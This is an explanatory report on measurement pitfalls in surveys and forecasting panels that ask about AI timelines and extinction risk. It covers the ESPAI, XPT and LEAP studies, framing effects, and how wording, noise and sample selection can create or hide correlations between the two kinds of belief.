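# Measurement pitfalls in studying how beliefs about AI risk vary together

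## What does it mean for beliefs about AI risk to vary together?

Researchers study beliefs about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through surveys and forecasting panels, and they focus mostly on two quantities. A *timeline estimate* is the date a person gives for AI reaching a defined level of ability, or the probability they give of AI reaching it by some date. A *risk estimate* is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)". Many observers think that people who expect powerful AI soon also expect disaster, while those who expect it late see little danger. They may be right, but survey answers also shift with question wording, question order and who takes part, and some of these shifts can create an apparent link between the two beliefs or hide a real one.

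The largest body of well-documented answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A survey that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025 had about 50% more respondents but a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with a set of statements about AI safety. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, gave both a date and a risk (the Summit survey).

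Forecasting panels are smaller and ask far more of each person. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters (people who forecast unusually accurately in past tournaments) argued for four months. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a 2023 follow-up in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics held discussions for eight weeks. The newest source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public that began with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

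### One question of each kind

ESPAI's best-known timeline question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should consider feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of them state how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half state the chance that it exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. To put the two formats on one scale, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers. The year in which the curve crosses 50% can serve as that respondent's timeline estimate. The average of the curves crossed 50% in 2047.

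In the matching risk question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment of the species. Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The timeline question assumes undisturbed science and the risk question doesn't, so correlating the answers means comparing beliefs about slightly different futures. Also, a mean three times the median indicates a skewed distribution, with many small answers and a few very large ones. Those few large answers strongly affect an ordinary correlation.

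### Correlation and cluster

Suppose six imaginary people answer both questions.

| Respondent | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 30% |
| B | 2034 | 10% |
| C | 2038 | 25% |
| D | 2042 | 5% |
| E | 2046 | 15% |
| F | 2050 | 5% |
| Average | 2040 | 15% |

A *correlation* (r) is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two answers move together. The calculation starts from each person's distance from the average. A is 10 years earlier than average and 15 points more worried, and the product of those distances, 150, counts towards a positive link. B is 6 years early but 5 points *less* worried, which counts 30 against it. Summing over all six people gives 260. Dividing by the largest total that distances of these sizes could produce puts the result on the −1 to 1 scale:

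r = 260 / √(280 × 550) = 0.66

Here 280 is the sum of the squared distances in years and 550 the sum of the squared distances in percentage points.

In this report, a positive r means that earlier timelines go with higher risk, so r for these six people is +0.66. Correlating the risk column with the calendar year gives −0.66 instead, because earlier years are smaller numbers, and some studies report their results that way.

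A *cluster* is a group of respondents whose answers to several questions are more similar to one another's than to other people's. D, E and F, who gave late dates and low risks, might form one cluster, and A and C might form another. B gave an early date and a low risk, which fits neither cluster. With only six people and two questions, we can't reliably tell whether B is an exception or a sign that there are no clusters.

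### A simple model of a survey answer

The distortions are easier to keep apart with a small model:

*recorded answer = belief + effect of the wording + random error*

and researchers observe the left-hand side only for people who take part.

A belief is the stable opinion a person holds. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks. These effects can be large. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks moved ESPAI's pooled date by about seventy years. The remaining variation in answers is random error. For example, someone who writes 5% on Monday might have written 10% on Thursday without learning anything in between.

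Participation determines whether there is an answer to record, so it is not part of the sum. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 ESPAI. He looked at the questions, objected to their perspective and declined, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His views on timing and risk are therefore missing from the data and do not contribute to the correlation.

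In practice, the terms of the model tend to move together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared ESPAI's researchers with the audience of an event at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of the same risk question. The audience's mean was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the researchers. Most of that gap probably reflects who chose to attend. The Harvard version also added a condition to the question and had respondents choose a range instead of entering a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. We can't tell from the averages alone how much each of these differences contributed to the 34-point gap.

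### A biased average is not a biased correlation

Now suppose an alarming phrase in the risk question adds 5 percentage points to everyone's answer. The average rises from 15% to 20%, which is a third too high. A's answer rises to 35% but is still 15 points above the average, and B's is still 5 points below it. Because everyone's distance from the average is unchanged, r is still 0.66.

The same holds if a question format pushes everyone's date 15 years later. It even holds if the wording doubles everyone's risk estimate, because the doubling appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels. So a framing effect that makes a survey useless as a forecast may do no harm to a study of how beliefs vary together.

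Other distortions do change r, but you can't detect them from the average. Each of the four distortions in the table below raises the average by 5 points.

| What happens | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 0.66 |
| The wording adds 5 points for everyone | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 0.66 |
| The wording adds 10 points for A, B and C only | 40 | 20 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 0.79 |
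| B, C and F happen to get a version that adds 10 points | 30 | 20 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 20% | 0.59 |
| D and F decline to take part | 30 | 10 | 25 | – | 15 | – | 20% | 0.43 |

When the alarming phrase affects only A, B and C, the people with early dates, the survey shows a stronger link than actually exists between people's beliefs.

When people are randomly assigned to see the stronger version, the extra points are unrelated to their timelines. They act as noise, which weakens a correlation (statisticians call this *attenuation*). With only six people, the result depends heavily on who gets which version. If B, D and F had seen the stronger one, r would have risen to 0.85. In a large sample with the same spread of beliefs, r would be about 0.59.

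The last row removes the two people who put the risk at 5%, as might happen if they thought the questionnaire silly and didn't answer it. Both gave late dates, so removing them weakens the correlation. Here too, the direction of the change depends on who is missing. If only B had not answered, r would have risen to 0.84.

A distortion affects how beliefs appear to vary together if its size differs between people, if the data mix several versions of a question, or if it changes who is in the sample. Otherwise, it affects only the average.

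### Averages, correlations and types

People who say that timelines and risk "go together" may mean that groups differ in their average answers, that answers correlate among the members of a group, or that people fall into distinct types. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Differences between group averages are the easiest to find. In the XPT, domain experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The experts also expected advanced AI sooner. Their median date was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters, according to the write-up by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. In ESPAI, respondents who did their undergraduate study in Asia likewise gave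 earlier dates for HLMI and higher median risks, as AI Impacts notes.

Such figures don't establish a correlation between individuals, as the six imaginary respondents show. Suppose A, B and C work on AI safety, and D, E and F are academics in other parts of the field. The safety researchers average 2034 and about 22%, and the academics 2046 and about 8%, so earlier dates appear to go with higher risk. But r is only 0.24 among the safety researchers and zero among the academics. Most of the 0.66 correlation comes from the gap between the two groups, so a survey that recruited from only one of them would find little or none of it.

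Whether two groups differ in their average timelines can depend on which timeline question they are asked. Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups ended their discussions far apart on risk, with medians of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The same 22 people's answers could therefore be used to report that views on timing are unrelated to the disagreement about risk, or that the two groups' timelines differ by four centuries.

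The order of the groups can also differ between surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than its experts did, 2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. LEAP's definition and participants differ from the XPT's, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

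Most of the interesting theories are about correlation *within* a group. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that many people answer every question about AI from a single overall feeling of doom. Heninger listed nine questions, from how soon AGI will come to how hard it is to govern AI research, and granted that some pairs ought to correlate, but it would be surprising if all of them did. In a quick check of three pairs of questions from ESPAI's 2022 data, the answers "didn't look correlated". One pair compared the chance of HLMI within ten years with the chance of extinction through loss of control. This is thin evidence in either direction. Heninger thought the survey was probably not relevant, since its respondents were machine learning researchers and the suspicion was about people who work on AI safety. A glance at the data can also easily miss a correlation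 of 0.2.

Conditional forecasts can be mistaken for evidence about correlation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These figures compare the same experts' forecasts for two futures, not the forecasts of experts who have early dates with those of experts who have late ones.

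The correlation across a panel may not show how much the typical expert thinks rapid progress raises risk. If every expert puts the risk at 10% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, then r across the panel is 1. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance arrives at an overall risk of 2.8%, and someone who gives it 90% arrives at 9.2%. But if some experts say 0.1% in both scenarios and others say 40% in both, those differences can outweigh the effect of timing, and r may be close to zero even though the typical expert believes that speed is dangerous.

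The strongest claim is that people fall into distinct types. Field reported that experts form two camps, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". Field based this on a network of correlations between the statements people agreed with. The "timelines" item also covered when humanity *should* build AGI, which is a preference and not a forecast. Its link with worry about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about whether people who expect AI soon are the worried ones.

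Beliefs can be strongly correlated without people falling into distinct types, and the reverse is also possible. If a thousand people's answers were spread evenly along a straight line from "2030 and 30%" to "2050 and 5%", the two beliefs would be perfectly correlated, but there would be no gap at which to divide people into types. If equal numbers of people instead formed four tight groups (early and worried, early and calm, late and worried, late and calm), the correlation would be zero, although a plot of the answers would clearly show the groups.

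## How far do answers move when the wording changes?

The clearest evidence on wording comes from *split-sample experiments*, in which researchers give different versions of a question to randomly chosen subsets of respondents. Because the subsets are random, they should hold similar beliefs, so a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the questions. AI Impacts included several of these experiments in ESPAI, and Grace and colleagues published the results in an academic journal in October 2025.

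The answers were collected in October 2023, two years before the paper, when AI researchers' opinions were changing fast. The pooled 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 about fourteen months later. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon". The 2023 dates are therefore poor evidence of what researchers expect now. The gaps between wordings are probably more durable, since the two largest also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

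### All tasks or all occupations

ESPAI describes human-level AI in two ways. HLMI requires machines to outdo people at every task. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any job, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

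In 2023, the pooled 50% date was 2047 among the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question and 2116 among the 774 who answered the FAOL question.

The order of these dates is strange, and so is the gap between them. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. FAOL should therefore come first or at about the same time, but respondents in all three surveys put it more than sixty years later.

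| Pooled forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap | 11 years | 21 years | 10 years |

The gap is much smaller at the 10% level. In 2023 the two groups nearly agreed about how soon human-level AI could conceivably arrive but differed greatly about how long it might take. So the size of the wording effect depends on which part of the forecast a researcher uses as the timeline estimate.

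Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts", but they suggest some possible explanations. Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. If so, the two questions are partly about different things, and the gap is not purely a framing effect. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without "major negative disruption", so people answering the FAOL question could allow for wars and other setbacks. The FAOL question also came after several questions about particular jobs, which may have affected the answers.

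The two versions differ in all of these ways at once, so the data can't separate the explanations. Adding the sentence about disruption to the FAOL question for half the respondents would be an easy way to test one of them. That sentence seems unlikely to account for most of the 69 years, because respondents would have to think it quite likely that something will hold science back for decades.

AI Impacts also tried a third approach that avoids asking for a date. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, then said how long they had worked in it and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extending each person's answers in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, much closer to the 24 years from the HLMI question than to the 93 years from the FAOL question. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, though,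 because one area of AI can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

### Years or probabilities

Even when the definition stays the same, the answer depends on whether respondents give years for fixed probabilities or probabilities for fixed years. The pooled HLMI forecast of the 875 people who gave years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The pooled forecast of the 837 who gave probabilities reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two.

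Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, so the gap between their answers can't be explained by their thinking of different events. For 2043, twenty years after the survey, the first group's pooled curve was above 50% and the second group's was still below it. Whether AI researchers as a group thought HLMI more likely than not by 2043 therefore depended on whether the survey form asked for years or percentages.

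Grace and colleagues found that the effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, but they don't explain it. People may treat the numbers in a question as hints. Asking for the year with a 90% chance implies that there is such a year, while asking for the chance within 10 years may suggest that 10 years is early. The curve-fitting may also contribute. If someone gives chances of 10%, 20% and 40%, they never name a 50% year, so the researchers have to extrapolate one from the fitted curve, beyond the last answer.

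Some respondents also struggled with the format. The researchers discarded answers from 206 participants who gave lower probabilities for later years, since the chance that a milestone has been reached cannot fall over time. When people wrote "never", the researchers entered 100 million years. This choice hardly affects the pooled dates, but it would affect an ordinary correlation computed from the raw years.

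A survey can still detect a change of opinion as long as the wording stays the same. Opinion moved enough between 2022 and 2023 to show up despite the framing effect. The more conservative format gave 34 years in 2023, which was still shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

### Where the wording made little difference

Risk estimates look much steadier. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

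| Respondents estimated the chance of this outcome from... | Number of answers | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These answers are close but not quite coherent. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a specific mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

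The doubling of the median exaggerates how much the answers changed. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share of people answering at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%. This clustering can also hide a difference. Adding the 100-year limit lowered the share answering at least 10% by six points, as it should have if some people expect the danger to come later, but the median stayed at 5%.

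Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%. AI Impacts takes the agreement across all four questions as evidence that the typical researcher really puts the risk at 5% or more.

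That is reasonable for the median, but the mean was less stable. It was 16.2% on the first of the three extinction questions and 9% on the fourth question. If anything, assuming that HLMI will exist should have pushed the number up. Perhaps people give fewer very high answers when they also have to leave room for four other outcomes. Researchers can ignore this if they only care about the typical answer, but not if they want a correlation, which depends heavily on the few people with very high answers.

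Answers changed least on the question of how much society should prioritise AI safety research. All respondents saw four examples of such research, and a random half saw a fifth, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. Among 1,329 people, the difference between the halves was 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.56). A sample of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.15, so any real effect is probably small. But adding one example is a mild change, and the five answer options, from "much less" to "much more", left little room for answers to shift.

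AI Impacts varied the wording of the three extinction questions and the safety question but kept the same answer format. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format, the answers fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a write-up by the institute and Bridget Williams. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that the team recruited several hundred people through the online platform Prolific and asked them about the same risks as the tournament's forecasters (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, which fell between those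 of the superforecasters and the experts.

The team then showed the same people eight or ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again, this time in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause dropped to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI it dropped to 1 in 30 million.

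The experiment changed two things at once, the format and the examples, and it covered only two of the four possible combinations.

| Median chance of extinction by 2100, any cause | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | no data |
| Answer as "1 in X" | no data | 1 in 15 million |

Readers argued about the missing combinations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One reader expected the format to matter even with few examples, because people see percentages in settings like elections, where most numbers lie between 5 and 95, and odds in settings like lotteries. Another suspected that the examples were responsible, and proposed an experiment in which one group would see percentages next to very rare events and another would see odds next to common ones, such as a 1-in-6 chance of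 rolling a five.

In a follow-up that Karger mentions in the interview, the team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that was left. So the examples do matter, and for some people they may account for nearly the whole effect. How much the format adds is still unknown.

Karger suggested that these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or that they might be trying to say the risk is tiny by choosing the smallest number on offer. If the second explanation is right, both 5% and 1 in 15 million are attempts to turn "very unlikely" into a number, not probabilities that the person held before the survey. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

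AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI has this problem, for several reasons:

- The effect is extreme and surprising, and had "only been observed once" to the knowledge of Katja Grace, who leads the survey.
- Someone who believes in a risk of 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, so 5% is an odd way to write a tiny number.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% means.
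- People who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If examples of rare events made people permanently more sceptical, those who had thought longest should have come across some and lowered their estimates.
- Even if the effect is real, the answers that people give after seeing the examples may not be the more accurate ones.

The second point is weaker than it looks. The college graduates' median was also 5%, not 0% or 1%, and the same people then gave 1 in 15 million. Many of them seem to have written 5% and later settled on a far smaller number, however odd that is. Grace and colleagues themselves raise a problem with the fourth point, which is that people may think a lot about AI risk because they are already worried about it. The last point seems right, and it applies in both directions. Nobody knows the true risk of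 extinction, so the experiment can show that at least one of the two answers is badly wrong, but not which one.

The ESPAI respondents are also a different population. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might exist among them but think quantitative training may make it smaller. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, who was surprised by the size of the effect, made a similar prediction about the XPT. Its experts mostly had settled views before they arrived, and its superforecasters were used to using probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the shift among AI researchers were a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

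Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the examples on superforecasters or experts. It had started a larger experiment on small probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov, using events whose frequency is known, so that researchers can see which ways of asking produce more accurate answers. With forecasts collected from a few hundred people, some methods seemed better than others, but Karger didn't yet know if the result would hold up.

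Karger also tried the method on Rodriguez during the interview. Asked for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the correct answer at about 1 in 50,000, so the lightning figure moved the estimate up and towards the truth. This is one person and one question, but it shows that reference points don't always push answers down. Their effect on extinction estimates is much harder to judge, because there is no record of past cases to check against.

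### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

In the ESPAI experiments, researchers could compare versions of a question. In November 2025, a dispute arose over a question that the Forecasting Research Institute had worded only one way in its LEAP survey, so no such comparison was possible.

The question came with three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and make a song as good as a major label's. Some homes have robots that can slowly load a dishwasher. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as "best matching" reality. On average, experts forecast 23% for rapid and 28%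 for slow.

Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario describes something close to human-level AI, and that panelists could not choose a scenario with less progress. Presenting so much progress as the minimum could shift people's sense of what is normal. Bouchard would have used stagnation or modest, incremental progress as the lowest scenario.

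Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the words "best matching" already cover this, because someone who expects stagnation can choose the slow scenario as the nearest of the three. Murphy said that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions allow for very low progress. Some people, Murphy added, had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if panelists had found the slow scenario too ambitious, they should have put most of their weight on it, but they gave it only 28%.

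Bouchard replied that nobody can rule out a framing effect from the results of a single version. If panelists had put 95% on the slow scenario, someone could just as easily have argued that they had seen through the framing. This seems right. "Best matching" gives the sceptic an option to choose, but the three descriptions can still influence how much progress a less certain person expects. No one could have learned from the HLMI answers alone that changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves the date by 69 years. But Bouchard had no evidence that the effect on LEAP was large. Tereick conceded that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios, and Murphy said that LEAP was running its own tests of framing, with results to follow.

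A second problem was easier to settle. The institute had reported the 23% as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress, but panelists had forecast a share of votes. The difference is easy to miss, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through it with numbers. To adapt that example, take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that 90% of the panel will pick "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will pick it even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then

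0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

and 36% is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the squared error. Working backwards with the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only a 4% chance.

Most panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The full question ran to three and a half pages, and many people may have just written down how likely they thought each scenario was. One panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted he had misread it. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, in proportions that are hard to determine. If a researcher used it as a timeline estimate, the answers from people who read the question correctly would reflect their beliefs about the panel's judgement as well as their beliefs about AI.

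The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about votes, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true but can still count the votes, which lets the institute score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Karger added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that person expects other experts to conclude. titotal accepted that scoring is useful but didn't think one question could separate the two. A forecast that half the panel will say "rapid" might come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggested first asking panelists how likely each scenario is, then asking separately about the votes.

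## Can wording create or hide a correlation?

Wording can change the correlation between people's timeline and risk estimates by adding scatter to their answers, or by shifting both estimates for some people. The size of the change depends on how large the shift is compared with the ordinary spread of opinion, and on whose answers shift. If wording shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, the correlation stays the same.

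### Noise

A question's *reliability* is the share of the variance in its answers that comes from real differences in belief. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If the reliability is 0.6, the other 40% of the variance comes from random error.

Suppose the errors in people's timeline estimates have nothing to do with the errors in their risk estimates, or with what they believe. When we multiply each person's two distances from the average, the errors raise some products and lower others, and over many people they cancel. So the top of the formula for r stays about the same. The bottom grows, because the errors spread the answers out. The result is

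observed r = true r × √(reliability of the timeline question × reliability of the risk question)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both questions have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3. One unreliable question can have a similar effect. If the timeline question were perfectly reliable and the risk question had a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.27.

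The Forecasting Research Institute has some data on the reliability of a related question. It asked LEAP's panelists twice, about nine months apart, how important AI will be in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards rate 7 and the rise of humans rates 10. The second time, 74% of participants gave a forecast within one level of their first, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a level. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. If people's answers within one round have a standard deviation of one level, that implies a reliability of about 0.6.

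This is probably too pessimistic, because it treats every change of mind as an error. AI advanced a lot in those nine months, and a panelist who changed their answer in response may have reported a real belief both times. Only the error on the day matters when we correlate two answers given on the same day.

Noise of this kind can't create a correlation, except by chance in a small sample. But the formula fails if the two errors are related. Someone who has just read an alarming article might give an earlier date and a higher risk than they would have the day before. The related errors then contribute to r.

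### Mixing two versions of a question

To get a bigger sample, researchers may combine people who answered different versions of a timeline question. The difference between the versions then adds noise.

To work out how much, it helps to put the answers on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 years to 20 is the same step as going from 50 to 100. Raw years are very sensitive to extreme answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median time until a 50% chance of FAOL is 70 years, while the mean is about 784,000 years, presumably because a few people answered "never". Those few answers remain extreme outliers even on a log scale.

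We assume that within each version, the answers have a standard deviation of one natural log unit, or a factor of about 2.7. This fits the raw data reasonably well. Adamczewski lists HLMI answers of 7, 20 and 50 years at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles, and FAOL answers of 20, 70 and 200 years. If the logs follow a bell curve, these figures imply standard deviations of about 0.95 and 1.1.

Now give each version to a random half of the sample. Relative to the combined average, one half moves up by half the gap and the other half moves down by the same amount. This adds (gap/2)² to the variance, and because the assignment is random, it adds nothing to the link with risk. Mixing the versions therefore multiplies r by

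spread / √(spread² + (gap/2)²)

The years format gave 17 years and the probabilities format gave 34, so the gap is ln(34/17) = 0.69, and the multiplier is 1/√(1 + 0.35²) = 0.94.

| Versions mixed | Typical answers | Gap in log units | Multiplier | r of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years and probabilities, for HLMI | 17 and 34 years | 0.69 (natural) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| HLMI and FAOL | 24 and 93 years | 1.35 (natural) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
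| Percentages and odds, for extinction from any cause | 5% and 1 in 15 million | 5.88 (base 10) | 0.32 | 0.16 |

For the last row, the assumed spread is one base-10 unit, or a factor of ten. That is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Even if the spread of opinions within each format were a factor of 100, the multiplier would be only 0.56.

The years in the table come from ESPAI's pooled curves, which are not the same as a typical person's answer. Using the medians of the raw answers instead (20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL) changes the multiplier from 0.83 to 0.85.

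Doubling the average timeline barely affects r, because people's estimates of when HLMI will arrive already differ by much more than a factor of two.

 

Mixing HLMI with FAOL reduces the correlation by about a sixth, in addition to the reduction from noise. If noise has already reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.3, mixing the two would reduce it further to about 0.25.

Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into one headline forecast, whose 50% date is 2073, arguing that journalists have mostly reported the earlier HLMI date and so given readers a one-sided impression of what researchers said. This is a good reason to combine the answers when describing the field as a whole, but combining them is a bad way to prepare data for a correlation between individuals.

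All of this relies on random assignment. If someone merged a survey that asked safety researchers about HLMI with one that asked other academics about FAOL, the safety researchers would seem to have much earlier timelines even if the two groups agreed. If they also gave higher risks, the merged data would show a positive r that came partly from the wording.

### Giving a person the same version twice

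Random assignment isn't enough if it happens once per person and applies to several questions. Suppose half the sample gets a version that lowers the answers to two questions, and the other half gets a version that raises both. People with low answers to one question will then tend to have low answers to the other, even if the underlying beliefs are unrelated. If the gap and the spread are the same for both questions, the correlation that appears from nowhere is

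(gap/2)² / (spread² + (gap/2)²)

This is 0.12/1.12 = 0.11 for a gap the size of the one between ESPAI's two timeline formats, and 8.63/9.63 = 0.90 for the gap between percentages and odds.

The second figure means that nearly all the variation in the combined data would come from the format. The college graduates who gave percentages first and odds second were asked both times about extinction from any cause and extinction from AI. Combining the two rounds would produce an almost perfect correlation between the questions. Some of it would be real, since extinction from AI is one kind of extinction, but the correlation would be about as strong even if none of it were.

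ESPAI has a mild form of this problem. To avoid confusing people, Grace and colleagues kept each participant in one timeline format for the whole survey, so a person who gave years for HLMI also gave years for every other milestone. The effect may be larger for some milestones than for HLMI. Among people who gave the year when they expected a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automated, 2043 was at the 85th percentile, later than most answers. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer for 2043 was 50%. If both sets of answers have the same bell-shaped spread on a log scale, their averages are about one standard deviation apart. Two milestones with gaps like this would show a false correlation of about 0.21.

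A researcher looking for people with "generally short timelines" across ESPAI's milestones could pick out some who gave early dates only because they were assigned the question format that produces them.

The problem doesn't extend to the link between timelines and risk. Everyone gave the risk as a percentage, and according to AI Impacts, the other random assignments were uncorrelated. Mixing the two timeline formats should therefore slightly weaken the correlation between HLMI dates and extinction estimates, and there is no obvious way it could create one.

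A survey that did vary the wording of both questions together could create a false correlation of either sign. Suppose it asks for the chance of AGI by 2040 and the chance of an AI catastrophe, and gives half the respondents an odds version of both questions. If the odds version lowers both estimates, low estimates for AGI will go with low estimates for catastrophe, and r will be too high. If a different pair of versions lowers the AGI estimates and raises the catastrophe estimates, r will be too low.

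### A deadline builds timing into risk

A deadline changes what a risk question is about. Imagine two people who both think that advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. One puts the chance of its arrival by 2100 at 95% and the other at 40%. If they expect any catastrophe to follow soon after arrival, their estimates of the risk before 2100 are

0.95 × 20% = 19%

0.40 × 20% = 8%

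The correlation between the two people's timelines and their risk estimates is real, and neither person has made a mistake. But it would be wrong to conclude that the person with the earlier timeline thinks AI is more dangerous.

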